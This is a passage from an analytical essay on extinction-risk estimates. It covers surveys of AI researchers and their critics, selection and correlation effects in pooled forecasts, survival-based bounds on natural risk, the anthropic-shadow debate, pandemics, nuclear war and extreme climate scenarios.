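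Critics have mostly attacked the survey's questions and respondents. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some made people assume machines will overtake humans at everything. The second complaint is fair for the question with the 9 percent mean, but the three versions in the table do not make that assumption. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done any careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, objected that the survey did not describe how extinction would happen.

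Critics also objected to the response rate. Grace and colleagues reached about 18,500 working email addresses, and 15 percent of the recipients replied. A reader commenting under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. She also noted that the six venues exclude the main conferences on AI ethics.

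Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied at length in *FAQ* (2025). The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered everyone $50 or an equivalent, and 95 percent of those who answered any question finished. Another survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4 percent. Her strongest evidence is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part to raise an alarm. In response to the charge that her funders, some of them linked to effective altruism, might have shaped the results, she says that money for this work is easy to find and that much of what she raises for the survey goes to respondents.

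That is a good defense of the median but a weaker one of the mean, which depends on how many people gave very high answers. If the 85 percent who didn't reply would have averaged half as much as those who did, the mean for everyone would be about 9 percent instead of 16. Nobody knows whether they would have. Grace found that people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and tended to give higher figures, and correcting for that would raise the mean.

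She also concedes that the survey can't separate literal extinction from permanent disempowerment and that, judging by respondents' written comments, they may have meant only a small share of the probability for literal extinction. So neither the 5 nor the 16 percent is an estimate of the probability that AI will kill everyone.

Grace's team collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. On the general question, the mean was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent, double the 2023 median. The response rate had fallen to 10 percent, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where the team found people to survey.

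The doubling of the median overstates how much researchers' fears grew in a year. People like round numbers, so the median of a survey like this tends to be either 5 or 10 percent. In 2024, with the three versions combined, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, compared with 41 to 51 percent in 2023, depending on the version. That modest shift was enough to move the median from 5 to 10, while the mean on the general question rose by only about two points.

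### Who gets asked

No method of averaging can correct for who was surveyed. In February 2026, 59 people attending a private summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent and their mean was 34 percent. The lowest estimate was 5 percent, the same as the median among the researchers surveyed in 2023.

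Part of the gap comes from the date, and part from the question, which covered every cause and not only AI. But most of it probably comes from selection. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, and the organisers chose whom to invite. One can also argue that these people know the subject best, so their answers deserve more weight. The researchers' survey gives this some support, since respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who hadn't. But that pattern is equally consistent with people thinking more about the risk because they already find it high.

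The combined average depends on how the two groups are weighted. Ignoring the difference in wording, it is 17 percent if each of the 1,321 researchers and 59 leaders counts equally, and 25 percent if the two groups do. No pooling formula can determine which weighting is right, because that depends on how much a specialist's opinion is worth compared with an ordinary researcher's.

The audience at a book talk is an even more selected group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll taken at a Harvard talk in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker was the paper's coauthor Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent.

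The book's title had presumably influenced who attended. The question also asked people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which the researchers' survey did not. And people picked from seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5 percent", which Kestin and Soares counted as 2.5 percent when calculating the mean, even for an attendee who thought the chance was one in a million.

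The change in answers during the evening is more informative than their level, because it compares the same people before and after. In between, they heard a 13-minute talk, about 35 minutes of conversation in which Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to Soares, and some audience questions. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their answer and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered it. Some newcomers may have learned something, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, a possibility Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The group's mean moved by more than six points in an hour, about three times as far as the researchers' mean moved between 2023 and 2024.

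Interview samples are even more selective. The non-profit Palisade Research published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda at no less than 10 percent. Palisade says that it approached people through its own contacts and that safety team members are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders hold these views, but they don't show how many do.

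Averages also leave out people who decline to give a number, although declining is a serious position. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish news summary, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80 percent, others thought the risk low, and a further group said too little is known to make any estimate.

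### When more answers add no evidence

In November 2026, Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The answers had a median of 10.0 percent and a mean of 10.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. They varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' answers, so the choice between median and mean makes no real difference, and the result looks far more solid than the researchers' result.

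The usual formula would place the true average within about 0.6 percentage points of 10.2 percent, but only if the 241 answers were independent. Models learn from much the same text, including published polls and articles about them. In Kauk's data, 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models are most probably repeating an average of what people have written.

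A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose all the answers have errors of the same typical size, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. Then *n* answers carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to two. With a correlation of 0.1 it is still fewer than ten, and however many models one adds, the number never rises above 1/*r*. Nobody knows *r* for these models. The narrow spread of their answers can't reveal it, because an error that all of them share moves them all together.

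In Kauk's results, more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, a pattern that doesn't look like plain copying. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 percent among the cheapest models to 13.2 percent among the most expensive. Kauk raises the possibility that better models' estimates reflect some information about their own abilities, but says the data don't show it. Newer models are also generally more capable, but they did not give higher estimates than older ones, which counts against the idea.

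Averaging is right when people have seen mostly the same evidence and judged it differently, which describes the argument about extinction fairly well. Independent evidence calls for a different kind of pooling. Suppose two people both start at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, and each learns a separate fact that multiplies the odds by 11. Each now estimates 10 percent, so any average of the two is also 10 percent. Someone who knew both facts would multiply by 11 twice and arrive at 55 percent. If some of the people estimating extinction risk do have separate reasons for alarm or for calm, every average in this section is too close to the probability they started from.

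### Which average to report

The median is the best first number for describing what a group thinks, because careless or extreme answers can't move it far. The mean should be reported with it, and should come first when the figure will be used to calculate expected losses. Before using the mean that way, it's worth checking how much of it comes from the highest few answers, as with the 60 percent in the example. The geometric mean of odds suits a small panel of practised forecasters who have thought hard about small probabilities. Anyone who reports it should say how many answers were zero and how they handled them.

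Any pooled number should be reported with the spread of the answers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, looked at the quartiles of the December 2024 survey and concluded that the field can't agree on anything, which the median alone would not show. Results from groups selected in different ways should be listed separately, each with its response rate. A fair report of the December 2024 survey would be that the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, a quarter gave 1 percent or less, a quarter gave 25 percent or more, the mean was 18 percent, and nine in ten of those invited did not answer.

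## Setting the baseline: natural causes

Natural risk is the extinction risk that would exist without human technology, from sources such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. This part of the total depends least on opinion, because people have survived these dangers for at least 200,000 years. That record sets an upper limit on the yearly risk, and the limit is so low that natural causes can account for very little of a 15 percent estimate. The limit holds only if survivors can infer something about the risk from their own survival, and only if modern people are no easier to wipe out than their ancestors were. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

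### The bound from survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from Ethiopian fossils of anatomically modern humans that are about 195,000 years old, which they round to 200,000. (Ord is the Toby Ord of the 1 in 6 estimate.) With a constant yearly risk of *m*, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is

(1 − *m*)^200,000.

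Humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years is 82 percent if the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is 1 in a million, 14 percent if it is 1 in 100,000, and about 2 in a billion if it is 1 in 10,000. Since a high yearly risk would make our survival so unlikely, we can set an upper limit on the risk, *m*, by choosing the lowest survival chance we are willing to accept. If that chance is 1 in 10, then (1 − *m*)^200,000 = 0.1, which gives *m* = 1 − 0.1^(1/200,000) = 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000. If it is one in a million, *m* is 0.000069, which the paper gives as roughly 1 in 14,000.

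The 1 in 10 figure is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000. It is not the chance that the risk is that high, which also depends on prior beliefs. Someone who initially thought every yearly rate equally likely would now see a 10 percent chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000, but that is a strange starting assumption because it implies a 99 percent chance that the yearly risk is at least 1 percent. More sensible assumptions give less than 10 percent.

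The bound tightens as the record gets longer. Fossils from Morocco may push the origin of *Homo sapiens* back to 315,000 years ago, our lineage split from the Neanderthals' perhaps 588,000 years ago, and the genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old. The table shows the yearly bound from each starting point and the risk it implies over the 74 years to 2100.

| Record starts with | Years | Ceiling if we accept a 1 in 10 fluke | By 2100 | Ceiling if we accept a one in a million fluke | By 2100 |
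|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.085% | 1 in 14,000 | 0.53% |
| Modern humans, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.054% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.32% |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 0.029% | 1 in 43,000 | 0.17% |
| Genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.0085% | 1 in 140,000 | 0.05% |

A 15 percent risk of extinction by 2100 is about 1,800 times the 0.0085 percent in the last row. I'd be wary of relying on that row alone, because several species of *Homo* died out during those 2 million years while the genus survived. The 1 in 870,000 figure therefore describes the risk to a group of related species better than the risk to any one of them. With the 0.085 percent from the first row, the ratio falls to about 180. The 15 percent risk is still 28 times the highest figure in the table, 0.53 percent, though that figure is about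 half of the superforecasters' 1 percent total.

These figures are upper limits, so a best guess would be lower. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses a formula for events that have never happened, which puts the yearly chance at 1/(3*n*) after *n* years without one. For 200,000 years without extinction, that gives 1 in 600,000 per year, or 0.012 percent by 2100.

The calculation also assumes a constant risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend this as a good approximation of how species die out in the fossil record, and if the risk varied, the same upper limit applies to its average. However, the record can't rule out a recent rise in risk.

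### Other species, and the hazards themselves

If the method works, its ceilings should fit with what we know about how long species last. Biologists measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years, where a rate of 1 means that a typical species has a 1 in a million chance of dying out each year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates for mammals ranging from 0.023 to 1.8, though other researchers have criticised the genetic method behind the lowest figure. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses 2 for vertebrates. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, found evidence that the true rate is well below the older benchmark of 1.

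A rate of 2 per million means a yearly risk of 1 in 500,000, or 0.015 percent by 2100. That is well under the ceiling from 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* but above the one from the genus, which is another reason not to treat 0.0085 percent as a hard limit. The risk was lower for species closer to ours. After a correction for gaps in the fossil record, the median hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted about 970,000 years, which implies a yearly risk of 1 in 1.4 million if the risk was constant. Humans are also unusually hard to kill off because we are numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything, although our large bodies and slow breeding raise our risk.

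One can also add up the hazards directly. The average intervals below come from the same paper, and the last column converts them into the chance of at least one such event before 2100.

| Event | Average interval | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Super-eruption (over 1,000 cubic km), 2018 estimate | 17,000 years | 0.43% |
| Super-eruption, 2004 estimate | 1.1 million years | 0.007% |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 0.015% |
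| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 0.0012% |
| Flood basalt (lava that covers a whole region) | 32 million years | 0.0002% |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years | 0.00007% |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 0.00004% |

These are the chances of each event, not of extinction. An asteroid 1 km across would be a disaster, but it probably wouldn't cause extinction. Even if every asteroid over 5 km, flood basalt, supernova and gamma-ray burst in the table killed everyone, the total chance of extinction by 2100 would be only 0.0016 percent. The asteroid risk should be even lower, because astronomers have already found more than 90 percent of the large objects that pass near Earth, according to Baum, and none is on course to hit us.

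Super-eruptions happen once every 17,000 years, about as often as the loosest ceiling allows for extinction itself. (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that this rate exceeds their ceiling of 1 in 14,000 per year, but it is slightly below it.) At that rate, humans must have lived through about a dozen super-eruptions, and the genus *Homo* through more than a hundred, so most of them can't be lethal to the species. For the yearly extinction risk to stay under 1 in 870,000, no more than about 2 percent of super-eruptions can kill everyone.

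The largest volcanic eruption of the past 2 million years was Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Researchers in the 1990s suggested that it nearly caused human extinction, and by one estimate the human population fell to about 1,000. Most later evidence points against this. People in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, lake sediments in East Africa show no volcanic winter, and most of the great apes had no population crash at the time. Early climate models simulated global cooling of 8 to 17°C, but a 2021 model found less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where people lived.

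### The anthropic shadow

Only people whose ancestors survived can study the geological record, so the record may make the world look safer than it is. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) names this problem and illustrates it with an example. Suppose a Toba-sized eruption has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in any million years, and people survive such an eruption only one time in ten. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without one. That leaves 550 planets with survivors, and survivors on 50 of them, or 1 in 11, would find evidence of an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times the rate survivors would find.

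The problem is worse for deadlier events. If a type of event always kills everyone, nobody will ever find one in their past, however common it is. For those events, Ćirković and colleagues write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They think the problem affects estimates for impacts, eruptions, stellar explosions and giant solar flares to the extent that those estimates rely on traces left on Earth. Telescope counts of asteroids, and of supernovae in other galaxies, are much less affected.

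Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already argued that Earth's survival doesn't rule out disasters that sterilise a typical region of space every 10,000 years. They therefore based their estimate on when Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising disasters were common, few regions would last long enough to produce late planets, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. From Earth's late formation they conclude, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such disasters happen on average no more than about once in a billion years. That limit makes the most exotic disasters, including a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, a negligible risk this century, but it doesn't cover disasters that kill people and leave the planet habitable.

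Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the anthropic shadow weakens the 200,000-year bound by supposing that humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before anybody could ask about extinction rates. If that step could come at any time, the bound weakens only slightly. In a world with a very high extinction rate, the few lineages that reached science would mostly have done so quickly, so their scientists would look back on a short record, whereas ours is long. Even if the step is as slow as possible, the upper bound on the annual probability of extinction rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

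The bound fails completely only if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop. Every scientist would then look back on a long record of survival, whatever the extinction rate, so the length of ours would not be evidence that the rate is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed delay implausible because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

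In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that even this much correction is a mistake. He agrees that survivors on a dangerous planet tend to see too few eruptions. But survival is also evidence that the planet isn't dangerous, and he shows that the two effects cancel exactly.

Suppose geologists find one eruption in the past 11 million years and, as before, people survive an eruption one time in ten. If the true chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per million years, the probability that exactly one occurs and people survive it is about 0.05 percent. If the true chance is 1 in 11, the probability is 3.9 percent, so the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The one in ten chance of survival multiplies both probabilities, so it does not affect this ratio. Survivors on planets with the higher rate would typically see one eruption in 11 million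 years, as Ćirković and colleagues calculated, but hardly any of those planets would have survivors.

Thomas adds a Martian called Jill, who studies Earth from her own perfectly safe planet, so nobody would accuse her of survivorship bias. She and her counterpart on Earth know all the same facts about eruptions and differ only in which of the two they are. It is hard to see why that difference should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

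A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reaches the same conclusion with a game of Russian roulette. You pick at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pull the trigger, and live. Before the second round, you can keep your gun or swap it for the other. People who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who swap survive about once in 1,000 games. Surviving the first round is therefore evidence about which gun you hold, but if you should never draw conclusions from your own existence, you would have no reason to keep it.

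The shadow argument does work under two assumptions that the post identifies. There must be a great many inhabited planets, and we must reason as if we were picked at random from observers at the same stage of their planet's history as us. Somebody at our stage would then exist whatever the rate of disaster, so our existence would be no evidence about that rate. But there is no obvious reason to choose that group over another, such as everyone who ever lives, and the answer changes with the choice. Thomas admits that his own view also rests on a contested principle about when to match one's beliefs to known chances.

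I think the replies are more convincing, mostly because of the roulette case. But the baseline doesn't depend on whether they are right. Mammals would have gone extinct at the same rate whether or not humans had survived, and astronomers count asteroids with telescopes, so these checks hold even if the anthropic shadow is real.

### Has modern society made natural hazards worse?

Baum objects, more simply, that 200,000 years of hunter-gatherers surviving disasters is weak evidence of how a society with power grids and global supply chains would cope, even if the asteroids and volcanoes are the same as ever.

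His best example is solar storms. In 1859 a burst of material from the Sun disrupted telegraph systems. Estimates of how often storms that size arrive range from once a century to once in 500 years, so people have lived through hundreds or thousands of them, nearly all harmless because there was nothing electrical to damage. A similar storm today could do trillions of dollars of damage. Bigger ones came in 660 BC, AD 775 and AD 994.

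Baum also worries about natural events that set off human ones. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an American missile-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected Soviet jamming ahead of an attack. He counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which a small asteroid or meteor prompted a military reaction. Even an eruption that isn't huge could do harm if it closed the Strait of Malacca or hit Taiwan, where much of the world's semiconductor industry is.

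All this is true, but most of it concerns the collapse of civilisation, which is Baum's main focus. His definition of global catastrophe includes a collapse from which people never recover, and the record is nearly useless for estimating that risk because civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. Anyone estimating existential catastrophe should take the objection seriously. Extinction is harder to bring about. A solar storm that ruined every power grid would still leave people who never depended on one, and, as *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments where humans live. Baum grants that being more numerous and more spread out may have lowered some of the risks. He doesn't estimate the total risk, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

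The survival bound still shows how much more dangerous natural hazards would have to have become. For them to carry a 1 percent risk of extinction by 2100, modern conditions must have raised the danger to more than 100 times the bound from the genus *Homo*, or about 12 times the bound from our own species. Most of that risk would then come from modern conditions, so it's debatable whether to call it natural. Baum would drop the distinction between natural and human-caused risks. But for dividing the total risk by cause, it seems more sensible to count a nuclear war triggered by a meteor mistaken for an attack as nuclear war.

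Baum's formula also shows that a short record without an extinction can't rule out much risk. When he wrote, nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years without causing an extinction, so the formula gives an annual probability of 1/(3 × 77), or about 0.4 percent, which compounds to 27 percent by 2100. This is not an estimate of the danger from nuclear weapons, because the formula gives roughly the same result for anything that has existed for 77 years without killing everyone, however harmless.

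### Natural pandemics

Baum's objection applies most strongly to disease, where it builds on a 2018 argument by the biosecurity researcher David Manheim. For most of human history, people lived in small, scattered groups. A pathogen that killed everyone it reached might have wiped out one group and died with it, leaving no trace that archaeologists could find. Today the same pathogen could travel by air to every large city within days. New diseases also have more chances to start, because more people live near wild animals and farms pack livestock together. The long fossil record therefore can't rule out a much higher risk from disease now.

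Other changes have lowered the risk, since our ancestors had no vaccines or hospitals and did not know what caused disease. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The recent record is relevant because it comes from a world with fast travel. *Global health 2050* reports at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between the 1918 influenza pandemic and COVID-19. None of these at least eight events in about a century came close to causing human extinction.

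Baum cites an estimate of 1.6 percent a year for a pandemic that kills at least 0.1 percent of the world's people, a threshold that COVID-19 probably passed. At that rate, we should expect slightly more than one before 2100. For natural pandemics to carry even a 0.1 percent risk of extinction by then, roughly one in every 1,200 of them would have to kill everybody, including people on remote islands. That isn't impossible, and a pathogen that kills slowly and spreads silently would be more likely to do it than influenza. But killing everybody is far more extreme than killing 0.1 percent of people, and nobody has data on how often a pandemic that did one would also do the other.

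Natural disease should therefore be listed separately from other causes. Published guesses of its probability range from 0.002 percent, from the superforecasters, to 0.05 percent, in the 2008 survey. For all other natural causes, 0.01 percent by 2100 is a reasonable estimate and 0.085 percent is a cautious maximum. If both are at the top of their range, natural causes contribute about 0.14 percent, which is less than a hundredth of a 15 percent total extinction risk but about a seventh of a 1 percent total.

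## Assessing climate change and nuclear war

Humanity's long record of survival can't be used to bound the risk from climate change or nuclear war, as it can for volcanoes, because nuclear weapons are 81 years old and people have never heated the whole planet before. The evidence comes mainly from physical models. In most of the disasters modeled, a great many people die but many others survive, so an estimate of extinction risk depends heavily on what happens to the survivors.

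### From disaster to extinction

The usual method multiplies three probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(event) × P(collapse, given the event) × P(extinction, given the collapse).

Published figures can supply all three factors for nuclear war. An older set of Metaculus forecasts gave a 9.6 percent chance that a nuclear war this century would kill more than a tenth of humanity, and a 0.384 percent chance that it would kill more than 95 percent. If losing 95 percent of people counts as collapse, the second factor is 0.384/9.6, or 4 percent.

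The third factor builds on guesses by Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has studied whether the survivors of a collapse would die out. For losses above 95 percent, her guesses lead to a 37 percent chance of extinction if the war also wrecks most infrastructure or badly disrupts the climate, and 55 percent if it does both. If the first case is twice as likely as the second, the average is 43 percent. The chain is then

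0.096 × 0.04 × 0.43 = 0.00165, or about 0.17 percent.

Humanity could also go extinct if a war killed between 10 and 95 percent of people and the survivors later died out. The same inputs give a 9.2 percent chance of such a war and a 0.88 percent chance of extinction if it happens, which adds 0.08 percentage points to the risk. The total is about 0.25 percent, more than three times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.074 percent.

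The 43 percent is the least reliable number in the chain. It is based on the assumption that every loss between 95 and 100 percent is equally likely, so half of these wars would leave more than 200 million people alive, roughly the world's population two thousand years ago. A 43 percent chance that a population that large would die out seems far too high. If the true figure is 1 percent, the probability of the first route falls from 0.17 percent to 0.004 percent. The chain also counts any war before 2100 that eventually leads to extinction, even if the last person dies centuries later, so it overstates the risk of extinction by 2100.

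### How hot it could get

The UN Environment Programme's annual report, published in October 2026, projects 2.8°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges in full, and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* notes that the outlook is worse than the previous year's because the United States left the Paris climate agreement and researchers revised past emissions upward.

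Those are central projections, and any risk of extinction comes from more extreme outcomes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) will base its next assessment on a new set of emissions scenarios. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) compares them with the old ones by running both sets through the same simple climate model.

| Scenario | Warming by 2100 | 5–95% range |
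|---|---|---|
| Old highest scenario (coal-heavy growth) | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| New highest scenario (governments roll back climate policy) | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Policies frozen at 2025 levels | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| Rapid cuts, aiming to stay below 2°C | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |

The top of the range has fallen partly because solar power, wind and batteries have become cheap and coal use has levelled off. Hausfather puts the gap between the old worst case and today's path at about 1.7°C, and attributes about 0.7°C of it to real cuts in emissions. The rest arises because the old worst case was never very likely. The scenarios' developers attach no probabilities to them and accept that the future could fall outside the range. The World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the modelling, warns in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. If policies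 stay as they are, the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 is about one in four.

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration in the atmosphere. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2°C, but water vapour and clouds amplify the warming, and the IPCC's best estimate is 3°C. Ord reads the IPCC's latest assessment as 95 percent confident that sensitivity is under 5°C. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the worst climate outcomes, cites the same assessment for an 18 percent chance that it is above 4.5°C. Together these readings imply a 13 percent chance that sensitivity is between 4.5 and 5°C, which seems too high for so narrow a range, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

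Newer satellite evidence counts against low climate sensitivity. Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy arriving from the Sun and the energy leaving for space, has grown since 2001. Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that models with low climate sensitivity can't reproduce that growth. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity*, compared 30 models with the satellite record. Models with sensitivities of 3 to 5°C best matched the size of the imbalance, though most of the 30 underestimated how fast it is growing.

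Warming may also be speeding up. Paddison (2026), in *Scientists are trying to solve the mystery*, reports a study that removed the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the solar cycle from five temperature records. It found that the world warmed by about 0.2°C per decade from 1970 to 2015, and by 0.35°C over the next decade. The climate scientist Michael Mann sees no evidence of an acceleration, and ten years is a short period for detecting one. If the faster rate lasted until 2100, total warming would be about 4°C.

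### Cloud breakup

Sheets of low cloud called stratocumulus cover large areas of subtropical ocean and reflect 30 to 60 percent of the sunlight that hits them. Schneider, Kaul and Pressel simulated these clouds in 2019 and found that they broke up once carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 parts per million. Losing them warmed the simulated world by a further 8°C. Carbon Brief's *Extreme CO2 levels could trigger clouds tipping point* explains that the clouds came back only when the concentration fell below 300 parts per million, so the change would be very hard to undo.

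The effect doesn't seem to be specific to one simulation. *Exploring subtropical stratocumulus multiple equilibria using a mixed-layer model* (2022) describes a much simpler model in which the clouds still broke up after the researchers switched off the feedbacks that the 2019 team had thought crucial. Switching off the water vapour feedback raised the CO2 concentration at which they broke up, so the threshold is less certain than the mechanism.

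Carbon dioxide could reach the 1,200 parts per million linked to cloud breakup this century only if emissions were far higher than anyone now projects, or if thawing permafrost and dying forests released an enormous amount. The concentration averaged about 425.6 parts per million in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*. The new highest scenario adds about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, and it takes about 7.8 billion tonnes to raise the concentration by one part per million. If all of it stayed in the air, the level in 2100 would be about 915. If oceans and land kept absorbing roughly half of emissions, as they do now, it would be about 670. At the scenario's 2100 rate of emissions, reaching 1,200 would then take about another 150 years. Cloud breakup therefore matters for an estimate of extinction over several centuries,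 but very little for one that stops at 2100.

### Whether warming could kill everyone

*Climate Endgame* collects the evidence on heat and food. About 30 million people now live in places where the average annual temperature is above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and along the Gulf. Under one fairly high scenario for emissions and population, about 2 billion would live in such places by 2070. In the four regions that grow 87 percent of the world's maize, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7 percent at 2°C of warming to 86 percent at 4°C. The IPCC thinks half to three quarters of humanity could face life-threatening heat and humidity by the end of the century.

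These numbers are consistent with a global catastrophe, but extinction would require much more damage. Ord, MacAskill and John Halstead, who researches existential risk from climate change, all conclude that warming is very unlikely to kill everyone directly. It happens over decades, which gives people time to move and change their crops, and it leaves cooler places near the poles and on high ground. Bad maize harvests kill through poverty and hunger, mainly in poor countries, so they would not kill everyone. Halstead built several models of direct extinction and struggled to get the probability above 1 in 100,000 over all time. Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times higher, but it also covers permanent collapse.

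The geological record contains evidence both for and against the idea that climate change could cause human extinction. In the IPCC's worst cases, temperatures would by the next century reach levels last seen about 50 million years ago, in the Early Eocene, when mammals were thriving and primates were spreading. But those animals did not depend on farming, and carbon is now rising faster than at any known time in the geological past. Kemp and colleagues add that climate change played a part in all five great mass extinctions.

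Kemp and colleagues mainly object that few researchers have studied the worst cases. By 2022 the IPCC had published 14 special reports, none of them on catastrophic warming. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 discussed the more extreme effects or knock-on crises such as famine, migration and war. This makes the absence of a known route to extinction weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The objection has some force, particularly against Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000, because a model built on known mechanisms can't include those nobody has studied. However, it doesn't imply any particular higher estimate, and Kemp and colleagues don't offer one.

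Most of their case concerns indirect effects. Warming could help new diseases spread or provoke wars between nuclear-armed states. Crop failures, debt crises and refugee movements could strike many countries at once and overwhelm governments that would have coped with any one of them. Warming could also create what the paper calls latent risk, meaning damage that people can live with in good times but that stops them recovering from another disaster. Halstead's best guess for the total indirect existential risk from climate change is also 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. The careers charity 80,000 Hours guesses about 1 in 10,000.

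Evidence on emissions has become more reassuring since 2022. That year, Kemp and colleagues could still write that the old highest scenario was the closest match to emissions to date, and their figure of 2 billion people in extreme heat comes from a scenario that now lies above the whole new range until 2100. Evidence on climate sensitivity has become slightly more worrying. There is still very little evidence on the question they care about most, how governments and food markets would behave at 3 or 4°C, and most of the remaining disagreement is about that question. A probability near 0.001 percent seems reasonable for extinction by 2100 through heat and hunger alone.

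### Nuclear winter

The blasts, fires and fallout of a nuclear war would kill people mainly in and around the countries fighting it. The threat to everyone else is nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities and oilfields rises above the weather, where rain can't wash it out, and dims the Sun for years, so crops fail far from the fighting.

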